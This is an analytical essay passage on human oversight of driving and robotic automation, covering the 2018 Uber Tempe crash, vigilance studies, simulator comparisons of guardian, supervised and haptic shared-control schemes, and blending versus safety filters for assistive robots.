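The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its type. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, which a few seconds of saved positions would have made obvious. The software also had no rule for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this.

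Uber had delayed emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited one second so that it could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not merely to reduce the force of the impact. In terms of the comparison formula, Uber cut the machine's false interventions and relied on the human catch rate to compensate.

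Removing the delay alone would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the car about 73 feet from Herzberg when the delay began. The brakes could physically have stopped it in just under 70 feet, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The software had lost more time in the preceding four seconds. When Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

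### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors.

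She had broken a clear company rule, but nothing in her record suggested she was a bad employee. She had completed Uber's three-week training course, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. She had also responded promptly about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system signaled that it was disengaging. The system didn't warn her of the fatal error until it was too late to make a difference.

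A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber said managers made occasional spot checks, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the recordings showed 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, other operators probably broke the policy without being caught. The NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

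Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person and installed a tablet that made recording easier, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. After the change, Uber's operator had nobody beside her to spot a hazard or object to her phone use, and she had to look away from the road whenever she recorded an event.

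### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The Volvo's built-in safety system warned of collisions and braked automatically for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's self-driving system took over, so the car had less protection when the less proven system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

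Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, 2.3 seconds earlier than Uber's alert. Automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided hitting her in 17 of the 20 runs, mostly by giving her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

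Those results are probably optimistic. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the upper limit for the pedestrian function, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have begun. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided some independent support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Still, crash data for ordinary cars show a reduction of only 9% in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, so 17 out of 20 is not a reliable guide to the system's usual success rate.

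Uber fixed the conflict between its system and Volvo's before it resumed testing in December 2018. It changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. Volvo's system could then act as a check on Uber's, much as Pratt had proposed that Guardian check other companies' self-driving software.

### How quickly attention fades

A defender of human supervision could fairly say that the Tempe crash shows only that companies should enforce their phone rules, because watching television is a choice. The vigilance decrement is involuntary, so the better evidence against relying on supervisors comes from people who were trying to pay attention.

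During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied radar operators in Britain's Royal Air Force and found that their efficiency fell by about 10 to 15% after half an hour. He recreated their task with a clock-like dial whose pointer jumped roughly once a second, and people had to press a button whenever it made a double jump. According to Gizmodo, this happened about 12 times per half-hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. People detected notably fewer double jumps within the first half-hour, and their responses slowed. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from this line of research.

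*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether the same thing happens in a self-driving car. Participants sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car drove itself past vehicles stopped at junctions. They had to press a button whenever a vehicle had stopped dangerously close to the lane, a hazard the automation supposedly could not detect. A summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), reports that the 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the start. They also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and described the task as difficult and stressful.

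Greenlee and his colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 60 drivers, which Rice University's *Warning* (2019) publicised. They varied how often stopped vehicles appeared and whether drivers could predict which side of the road the vehicles would be on. Drivers did worse at detecting the vehicles when they appeared more often or in unpredictable places. This suggests that monitoring tires people out rather than just boring them. If so, giving a supervisor extra tasks to keep them alert would make their monitoring worse, and Uber did something similar when it combined two jobs.

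In the second experiment, most of the decline had happened by the second ten-minute period. False alarms fell as well, so part of the decline may reflect a growing reluctance to press the button. The task was also quite unlike ordinary driving. Each stopped vehicle was visible in fog for only about a third of a second, and a dangerous one appeared about once a minute on average, far more often than a real system should fail. The experiments are good evidence that attention declines, but the 30% figure doesn't apply directly to real roads.

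Detection can also decline during manual driving, so a fair comparison requires people to drive both manually and with automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, made that comparison using partial automation that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. With the automation on, drivers started braking or steering later in response to hazards and came closer to a collision. When driving manually, most acted before the danger became urgent.

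### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

A supervisor can watch the road and still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 Volvo employees on a test track in a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. The car followed another for 30 minutes, until the lead car swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead. Drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle from a bend about 11 seconds earlier.

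| Drivers | Preparation and reminders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief instructions, no reminders | The car braked by itself; one driver steered before it did |
| 16 | A two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | 30 minutes of classroom training, reminders to watch the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | The same training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

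Researchers told the 30 drivers in the first group to supervise the car but keep their hands off the wheel. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake for the obstacle, and 21 (28%) hit it. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel.

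The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. Several said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. They had spent half an hour watching the car drive well, and that experience seems to have influenced them more than a lesson about its limits. They had learned not to intervene because the car drove well, which is another example of Bainbridge's irony.

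Victor and colleagues describe the drivers as crashing with their eyes on the obstacle, which slightly oversimplifies what happened. At least 12 of the 21 were looking towards it when it first became visible, but 38% of those who crashed in the two trained groups glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with only 7% of those who avoided it. Inattention therefore played a part, though it can't explain all the crashes.

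Drivers on a real road may do better, because they would not have researchers in the car or know that they were in an experiment, and hitting a real car would matter more than hitting an inflatable one. But the participants had been driving for only half an hour, and supervisors who use a system every day have much longer to learn to trust it. If the 28% figure is roughly right, humans catch about 72% of errors of this kind soon after training, and they may catch fewer after months without a failure.

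### Do the remedies work?

After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that monitored whether the person in the driver's seat was looking at the road. If they looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. This added a guardian arrangement to supervised automation, with the camera system monitoring the person who monitored the car. The camera system also makes errors. It can miss a driver who is staring blankly ahead, and drivers may come to ignore it if it chimes too often for harmless glances.

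Reminders do help keep drivers' eyes on the road. In the test-track study, none of the 16 drivers in the second group looked away for more than eight seconds, compared with more than a third of the first group. But they were monitored unusually well, by a researcher in the back seat who watched video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders by hand. The study therefore doesn't show how well an automatic camera would have done. Even with the reminders, five of the 16 hit the bag. A camera would very probably have detected the Tempe operator looking at her phone, but it can't detect whether a driver who is watching the road understands that the car is not going to brake.

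How the car should respond to an inattentive driver is a separate problem. Cabrall and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, distinguish two uses of eye tracking. A car can let the person drive and switch on automation when they become distracted, or it can drive itself and force a distracted supervisor to take over. They say carmakers have roughly followed the second approach. Forcing a takeover punishes inattention and may discourage it, but it gives drivers control when they are least ready. Slowing the car while sounding an alarm seems safer.

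Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours per shift, with a compulsory break after four and a half, to four hours, with a break after two. This was sensible, because Mackworth had found that shorter spells, breaks and feedback all helped people stay vigilant. But two hours is still four times Bainbridge's limit of half an hour, and in Greenlee's second experiment detection had dropped within 20 minutes. The car in Tempe had been on public roads for only 39 minutes when it crashed. Test crews might be able to change places every quarter of an hour, but this is hardly practical for ordinary drivers.

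The test-track results give little reason to think training helps. About 27% of the drivers with classroom training crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only read the manual, a difference too small to be meaningful in groups of this size. But the class lasted only 30 minutes, and some drivers had taken it as much as two weeks before the drive. Uber's new course was more thorough, with at least 30 hours of instruction and assessment that included emergency manoeuvres. The NTSB reports no measurements of whether it improved the operators' ability to catch errors.

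Uber's other main change was to bring back the second operator. If one person catches 72% of dangerous errors and a second catches 72% of those the first misses, together they catch about 92%. This assumes their misses are independent, which they may well not be, because two people who have watched the same car drive well for weeks could easily both expect it to brake. The second operator would probably help more by discouraging the first from watching television than by catching missed errors. Of all the remedies, a second operator seems most likely to have prevented the Tempe crash, although it doubles the number of people needed and no experiment has measured how well it works.

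Human supervision still has some use. Most of the test-track drivers avoided the obstacle, and attentive operators must have prevented some crashes that were never recorded. Misuse is also predictable enough for companies to design against it. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that investigators have made this point after other crashes. Yet *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that observers tend to blame the driver even when they could not reasonably have avoided the crash.

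### Taking the supervisor out of the car

A company can instead stop relying on anyone in the car. This sets the human catch rate in the comparison formula to zero, so the machine's own error rate has to be low enough. Uber's 2018 system made far too many errors for that. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 and has published evidence that its system's error rate is low enough.

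In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with those of human drivers. Trent Victor, who had led the test-track study at Volvo, was a co-author. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. Waymo has driven many more miles since, so newer estimates should be more precise.

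The researchers calculated Waymo's crash rate from its mileage and the crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator. They compared it with a human benchmark built from crash and mileage data for the same cities and similar types of vehicle and road, which is more careful than using a national average. They focused on crashes that caused injuries or set off airbags, because people often don't report minor scrapes, while Waymo has to report even small collisions.

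Waymo's involvement is a reason for some caution, though the crash reports are public and others can check the calculations. The choice of benchmark matters more, because it represents human drivers as they are, including drunk and exhausted ones and people in old cars without emergency braking. Someone choosing between a driverless taxi and a guardian arrangement would want to know how Waymo compares with an ordinary driver in a new car that has good crash prevention. Waymo's lead would probably be smaller in that comparison, though a 96% reduction could shrink a lot and still leave Waymo ahead. 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths, since US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

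Driverless taxis still get help from people. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, such as a junction with some lanes closed for roadworks, it can send a question to remote staff, who see its camera images and answer or suggest a route. According to Waymo, the software stays in control of the car throughout and can reject the suggestion. Remote staff help with situations the software has flagged as difficult, often when the car has already slowed or stopped. Unlike Uber's operator, they don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours.

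This avoids much of the vigilance problem, but remote staff can't catch an error the software doesn't flag. In Tempe, Uber's software didn't detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for remote staff to help. A person in the car can also notice things after a crash that the software has missed. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

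## A simulator experiment that tested both arrangements

In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) used a driving simulator at the University of Michigan to compare a guardian, a supervised autopilot and a version in which driver and machine steered together. The same people used the same automation each time, and only the division of roles changed, so the experiment could isolate the effect of who watches whom. Crash records can't do this because the cars they cover differ in age, equipment and owner.

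### Ten obstacles, four of them hidden

Eleven people aged 23 to 40 steered a simulated military vehicle along an 850-metre track at a constant 10 metres per second, about 22 mph. Each run lasted about 90 seconds. Ten low cylinders stood on the centre line, 40 to 50 metres apart, and the driver had to keep close to the line while steering round them. Each cylinder appeared on screen when it was 40 metres ahead, which left about four seconds to react. Neither the driver nor the automation could brake.

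In every run, the researchers made two obstacles invisible to the driver and withheld the positions of two others from the automation. The driver and the automation could both detect the other six. The hidden obstacles changed at random from run to run, but the drivers knew how many to expect. When driving alone, the drivers and the automation each hit every obstacle hidden from them and no others. Both therefore had an error rate of 20%, far higher than on any real road.

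In the first scheme, a guardian arrangement called Active Safety, the driver steered. When the automation detected that the vehicle was about to hit an obstacle, it took over the wheel, steered round the obstacle and switched itself off. In Autopilot, which is supervised automation, the machine steered and the driver watched. A driver who thought the automation had missed something pressed a button on the wheel to take over, and pressed it again to hand control back. In both schemes, the driver and the automation traded control. In the third, haptic shared control, they steered together the whole time. Each person drove three runs with each scheme and three steering alone, in random order.

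### How a motorised wheel shares the steering

The automation planned a path six seconds ahead and revised it every 0.3 seconds. Each new plan started from the wheel's current angle, so it took account of what the driver was already doing. A motor then pushed the wheel towards the planned angle:

Motor command = *k_p* × *e* + *k_i* × (*e* added up over time)

Here *e* is the gap between the planned angle and the actual one. The first term grows with the size of the gap, and the second grows for as long as the gap lasts. For haptic shared control, the researchers set *k_p* to 40 and *k_i* to 80. If a driver held the wheel 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) away from the planned angle, the motor command would be 4 volts at first and 12 volts a second later. The second term was reset to zero once the wheel had settled on the planned angle.

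The driver takes over by gripping the wheel and tensing the arm muscles, without pressing a button. This makes the arms stiffer, so the driver's steering overrides the motor's. Relaxing lets the motor turn the wheel. The driver can also feel which way the automation is steering. If it has missed an obstacle, the wheel resists the driver's swerve, but the driver can push through.

A stronger motor helps more when the driver is wrong but is harder to override when the automation is wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues wanted drivers to be able to override the haptic system easily, but they gave Active Safety a stronger motor, with settings of 55 and 100, so that it could take control from a driver who was still holding the wheel.

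### Which obstacles the drivers hit

| Scheme | Hidden from nobody | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automation | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Safety (guardian) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Autopilot (supervised automation) | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
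| Driver alone | 0 of 264 (0%) | 66 of 66 (100%) | – | 66 of 330 (20%) |
| Automation alone | 0 of 24 (0%) | – | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

Every scheme did far better than either party alone. But the guardian caught only 47 of the driver's 66 errors (71%), while people supervising Autopilot caught 65 of its 66. One would expect the opposite if machines were better watchers than people, which is the usual argument for guardians.

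The two schemes also failed in different ways. Nineteen of the guardian's 22 hits came from driver errors that it didn't correct. Under Autopilot, nine of the ten hits involved obstacles that the automation could detect and had always avoided when driving alone. Some drivers may have taken over needlessly. Others may still have been steering after dodging the previous obstacle, which came only four or five seconds earlier. The paper doesn't say which of these happened.

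Autopilot's advantage therefore depends partly on how common errors were. If each party had missed one obstacle in 23 instead of one in five, and the experiment's other rates had stayed the same, the guardian and Autopilot would have tied. With rarer errors, the guardian would have been ahead. If each party had missed one in a hundred, both schemes would have caused more hits than a driver alone. This calculation isn't a forecast, because the other rates come from a handful of collisions and would surely change if faults were rare. But it shows that a 20% fault rate makes a scheme that catches errors well and interferes too much look better than it would if faults were rarer.

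Adding a second party also caused some collisions. Across the three schemes, drivers hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both parties could detect, although neither party had hit a visible obstacle when alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the automation to a back-seat driver who distracts the person at the wheel. If the nine hits had been distributed at random among the visible obstacles in the three schemes and the manual runs, all nine would have occurred in the three schemes only about 4% of the time. That is suggestive, but eleven drivers are too few to settle whether the second party caused the hits.

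The small sample also weakens the paper's main conclusion that haptic shared control was best overall. The three schemes did not differ significantly in hits (p = 0.398), and haptic shared control had only four fewer hits than Autopilot (six versus ten). The combination of scheme and hidden obstacle did have a significant effect (p = 0.036). When the driver couldn't see the obstacle, the guardian did significantly worse than both other schemes. The schemes did not differ significantly for the other obstacles.

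### Why the guardian did badly

Bhardwaj and colleagues observed that drivers were often unwilling to let go of the wheel when the guardian took over. The drivers saw a clear road, felt the wheel turn by itself and held on. Some steered into the invisible obstacle and others barely missed it. Under Autopilot, the machine was already steering, so drivers had no reason to resist when it swerved.

The motor's strength can't explain the difference, because the haptic system had a weaker motor and let through only three of these 66 errors. The timing of the push probably mattered more. Drivers using the haptic system had felt the automation steering since the start of the run, whereas the guardian did nothing until it suddenly pulled at the wheel.

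The result is therefore evidence against guardians that have to overpower the driver to steer. It is much less relevant to emergency braking, which doesn't require that and which the experiment couldn't test because the simulator fixed the car's speed. Braking is also what guardians have done best on real roads, where it roughly halves front-to-rear crashes. A car could avoid the conflict over steering by disconnecting the steering wheel from the front wheels during an emergency swerve, but Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it might then take longer to give control back.

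An invisible obstacle is also an unusually hard test of a driver's willingness to yield. A distracted driver who feels the car swerve can look up and see why, but the drivers in the simulator could not see the obstacle even if they looked.

### Late swerves and short runs

According to the paper's abstract, Autopilot performed worst when the automation was at fault. This is true of how drivers avoided the obstacles they didn't hit, but Autopilot had fewer hits than haptic shared control (one versus two).

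| Obstacles hidden from the automation | Distance from the obstacle when the swerve began | Typical distance from the centre line during the swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Active Safety | 11.0 m | 2.69 m |
| Haptic shared control | 9.7 m | 2.87 m |
| Autopilot | 8.3 m | 3.15 m |

Drivers supervising Autopilot began to swerve 2.7 metres later than those already steering under Active Safety, a delay of about a quarter of a second at 10 metres per second. The Autopilot drivers also swerved wider. The simulated road was 8 metres across with a 6-metre shoulder on each side and no oncoming traffic, so a late, wide swerve did no harm. On a narrow road it could cause a head-on crash.

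Haptic shared control had a milder version of the same problem. Drivers kept both hands on the wheel, but they still swerved later and wider when the automation missed the obstacle than when it detected it. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that drivers relied too much on the automation and that its motor was too strong.

Even these results probably show supervision at its best. In the recorded runs, each person spent only about four and a half minutes with each scheme, so their attention had little time to fade, and they knew that the automation would miss two obstacles every 90 seconds. On the Volvo test track, where the car had driven well for half an hour before a single failure, drivers avoided the obstacle only 72% of the time, compared with 98% in the simulator. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that people probably handle a rare fault very differently from one they expect.

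The conditions may have helped the guardian too. Its drivers knew that it might take over the steering to avoid something they couldn't see, yet the vehicle still hit the obstacle more than a quarter of the time. Someone who has owned a car for years and never had it swerve on its own might resist even harder.

### Other side-by-side tests

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how drivers take over from automation, but *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites only a few that compared shared control with traded control. One of the earliest, reported in *Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* (Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues), took place in the desert at Fort Bliss, Texas, in 2008. Thirteen soldiers operated a robot vehicle from inside another moving vehicle, over a course of about 3.3 kilometres.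 The course included barrels, which the robot could detect, and traffic cones, which were too short for its sensors.

The soldiers used three methods. In the first, they drove the robot by remote control. In the other two, the robot drove itself, and the soldiers intervened either by taking over by remote control when necessary (traded control) or by moving a target point on the screen (shared control). The target was 20 to 60 metres ahead of the robot, which worked out its own path to it.

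| Method | Time for the whole course | Time per obstacle | Time stopped per obstacle | Average distance from the ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control throughout | 1,004 s | 19.6 s | 0.02 s | 1.21 m |
| Traded control | 1,426 s | 26.4 s | 2.78 s | 1.21 m |
| Shared control | 1,471 s | 30.8 s | 0.73 s | 2.25 m |

Shared control cut the time spent stationary, because soldiers using traded control had to stop the robot before they could take over, but it did worse in most other respects. The soldiers rated it 4 out of 10, compared with 9 for remote control, and complained of "fighting the bot". All 13 were trained tank drivers used to direct control, and they had only half a day to learn the system. The shared method also gave them no force feedback, so they had to watch the robot to work out what it would do next. The results show problems with one clumsy interface, and they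 don't include collisions, so they can't be used to calculate how often errors were caught under any of the methods.

Metcalfe and colleagues, from the same team, described what appears to be the same test in a 2010 paper published by SPIE, an engineering society. They concluded that supervisory control helped under some demands but needed more work before soldiers would find it useful.

Another experiment studied the moment when a self-driving car returns control to its driver. *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021), a note on the research by the simulator company Cruden, points out that this will happen often if cars can drive themselves only in some situations. In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* (2020), Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues had 30 people do something else while a simulated car drove, then take over and steer round a stationary car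 five or seven seconds ahead. The car either returned control all at once or used haptic shared control to help with the lane change.

With haptic help, drivers turned the wheel more smoothly and left more room behind the car ahead, but less room beside it when they passed. Their ratings of the two methods did not differ significantly. Van Dintel and colleagues think the guidance steadied the drivers but made it slightly harder for them to take the path they wanted. The experiment supports a gentler handover, but it did not test how well people catch errors, because the drivers knew when they had to act.

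De Winter and colleagues describe another simulator study, by Bhardwaj, Lu and others in 2020, that tested the disconnected steering wheel. The automation took over to steer round a pedestrian, and the driver could no longer interfere. It avoided the pedestrian every time it worked as intended. With haptic shared control, many drivers still crashed when the automation was right, because avoiding the pedestrian also depended on their own steering. But when the automation did nothing or steered into oncoming traffic, the disconnected wheel led to more crashes than haptic shared control, because drivers couldn't intervene.

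### The Delft debate

De Winter and Abbink, of Delft University of Technology, had debated sharing and trading in front of their students for ten years before they and Petermeijer wrote a paper about the debate. The paper starts with a list of six pitfalls of automation. People lose track of the road or of what the system is doing, lose their skills, and swing between too little work and too much. They also take more risks when they feel protected, rely on automation when they shouldn't, and switch it off when it would help.

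Abbink blames these pitfalls on traded control and argues for haptic shared control as long as the driver remains responsible for the car. He says traded control works in aviation because airlines train their pilots thoroughly and pilots usually have time to respond. Ordinary drivers have neither advantage. A driver who constantly feels the automation's forces should learn its limits, stay alert and be able to correct it without switching it off. Abbink cites a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and others, in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers using haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all those who had let the car steer itself ran off the road.

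De Winter replies that such a failure at such a moment is very rare, and that haptic shared control offers little in ordinary driving. In one simulator study, it brought drivers on average just 13 millimetres closer to the centre of a narrow lane. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106 km/h, and so used up some of the added safety. Driver and car will also sometimes push in opposite directions, for example when only one of them starts to change lanes. De Winter adds that constant guidance might erode skills as badly as traded control does, but neither he nor Abbink, who holds the opposite view, has long-term evidence.

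He mainly argues that a driver who stays involved can keep making mistakes. Using the results for the disconnected wheel, he supposes that the automation steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into danger in 1%. In 1,000 emergencies, he expects 10 collisions when the automation takes over completely, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

This calculation covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out false interventions. With the wheel disconnected, the driver couldn't counteract a needless swerve, and such swerves could be the main drawback of a guardian with that much power.

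The sharpest disagreement is over automatic emergency braking. Abbink wants to leave it out of the debate because it acts only at the last moment, when a person could no longer respond, and nobody relies on it for normal driving. De Winter accuses him of removing an inconvenient counterexample. Both have a point, because traded control includes both supervised automation and guardians, which step in while a person drives. Most of Abbink's objections concern supervised automation, where a driver who has stopped driving must suddenly start again. De Winter's best examples, emergency braking and emergency steering, are guardians. One can therefore accept both Abbink's case against partial automation and De Winter's case for emergency braking.

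Petermeijer, the mediator, tells Abbink that there is little evidence that keeping hands on the wheel keeps drivers attentive, and tells De Winter that the large share of crashes blamed on human error doesn't show that automation would do better. He also describes a test-track comparison in which the same software steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers with traded control switched the automation off by taking over, while those with haptic shared control corrected it but felt the wheel push back. The drivers preferred shared control, although Petermeijer expects both responses to annoy people in everyday use.

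He proposes that the choice depends on the complexity of the environment. On a motorway, where the automation can warn the driver well in advance, traded control should work best. In moderately complex traffic, the automation's limits are harder to predict and the driver may have to act at once, which favours haptic shared control. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to take over entirely. Emergency braking fits this scheme because the decision is simple. When a crash is about to happen, braking hard is almost always right.

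The proposal is sensible, but Petermeijer's curves of performance against complexity are hypothetical. Complexity is also partly a proxy for how often the machine fails and how much warning it gives, and both can change while the streets stay the same. He expected traded control to spread to harder environments as the technology improved, and Waymo's taxis now drive in cities with nobody at the wheel. For cars that still need a driver, the proposal is difficult to apply in practice because a single journey can run from a motorway into a city centre. A car that switched arrangements to suit each road would need to hand over control just as the driving became harder.

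## Robots that share control with their users

In the Michigan simulator, the automation was built to do the same task as the driver. Robots that help people with everyday tasks often lack information about the person's goal. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick may want the cup or the glass beside it, and only the person knows which. Help from the arm can still be useful, because steering it through every movement by hand is slow and tiring.

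A robot can help in two main ways while the person stays in charge. It can continuously mix its own commands with the person's, which is called blending. Or it can act as a guardian, carrying out the person's commands unchanged until one would be dangerous.

### Blending and goal inference

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that one formula covers many existing ways of helping someone operate a robot:

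Executed action = (1 − α) × human input + α × robot input

When α is 0 the person has full control, and when it is 1 the robot does. α can change from moment to moment and usually rises with the robot's confidence in its estimate of the person's goal.

The robot can infer the person's goal from their movements. Suppose the cup and the glass are equally likely at first, and people push the stick left 60% of the time when they want the cup and 20% of the time when they want the glass. After one push to the left, the probability of the cup is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. After a second, it is 90%, if the pushes are independent. But if the person has a tremor that pulls the stick to the left, the robot will calculate the same high probability for the cup even when they want the glass.

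In an earlier experiment, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa used a simpler measure of confidence, based on distance:

*c* = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*)

Here *d* is the distance from the person's current position to the object the robot has picked as the goal, and *D* is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. Suppose *D* is 100 cm, α equals *c*, and the cup is straight ahead. The person's command would make the hand drift right at 6 cm per second, while the robot's would move it left at 1 cm per second. At 80 cm from the cup, α is 0.2 and the hand drifts right at 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 1 = 4.6 cm per second. At 30 cm, α is 0.7 and the drift is 1.1 cm per second.

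Choosing α is hard. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out that the right value depends on the task, the user's skill and preferences, and how uncertain the robot is. Some engineers use a fixed value instead. In *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), the researchers used a rule of thumb to give the operator and the obstacle-avoidance software a fixed weight of one half each.

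### How much help people want

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment measured how well blending worked and how much people liked it. Eight students used their arm movements to steer a robot called HERB, which had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. Each student did easy and hard versions of the task. In half the tasks, HERB's own commands aimed at the correct object. In the other half, they aimed at whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one.

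The students tried two kinds of help. In the timid mode, α rose with HERB's confidence but stopped at a maximum, so the person never lost control. In the aggressive mode, HERB took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

| Task | HERB's aim | Faster mode | Mode the students preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Right | About equal | Split |
| Hard | Right | Aggressive | Aggressive |
| Easy | Wrong | Timid | Timid |
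| Hard | Wrong | Timid | Timid |

A task took about 28 seconds on average, and the aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall. The robot was wrong half the time, so this difference is weak evidence of which mode would be faster with a better robot. The distance measure also made the errors worse, because when a hand has to pass near the wrong object, the robot's confidence in that object rises, and in the aggressive mode the robot then takes over.

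The students generally preferred the faster mode, but on easy tasks where HERB was right, some chose the slightly slower timid mode because they felt more in control. After seeing HERB make a mistake, students said they no longer trusted the aggressive mode and couldn't tell from its movements whether it was right. Eight students are too few to establish how common each preference is, but the experiment shows that a designer who optimises only for speed will give some people a robot they don't want.

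### When two safe inputs make an unsafe one

Blending can fail even when the robot guesses the user's goal correctly. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, points out that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. This matters particularly for powered wheelchairs, because many of their designers had adopted blending.

Suppose a post stands in front of a wheelchair, and the chair's centre must pass at least 50 cm to one side to clear it. The person steers to pass 60 cm to the left, and the software steers to pass 60 cm to the right. Both paths are safe, but with α at 0.5 the two commands are averaged and the chair drives straight into the post. It hits the post for any α between about 0.08 and 0.92, so a blend is safe only when one party has almost complete control. The software then either overrules a person who chose a safe path or hardly helps.

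Trautman proposes that the software consider several safe routes instead of one, and choose the route that best combines safety, efficiency and agreement with the person. In the example, it would find the route on the left and help the person follow it. He proves that averaging the two best paths is generally not the best choice by these criteria when the person or the software has more than one plausible route. He ran no experiments, so his paper doesn't show how often real wheelchairs get into this situation.

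A defender of blending could reply that the software should infer which side the person has chosen before it plans its own path. The person and the software would then both steer left, and the average would be safe. Trautman objects that this counts the person's input twice, once in the robot's plan and again in the average. The objection is statistically fair, but for a wheelchair user, giving too much weight to their own safe choice is a much smaller problem than a collision.

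### Filters that step in only at the edge

A *minimal-intervention filter* avoids averaging altogether. It checks whether the person's command would keep the robot within a set of safe states. If so, the robot carries it out unchanged. If not, the robot substitutes the safe action closest to the one the person asked for:

Executed action = the safe action *u* that makes |*u* − human input| as small as possible

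The table compares a filter with equal blending for the wheelchair and the post. The blending software always aims to pass 60 cm to the right.

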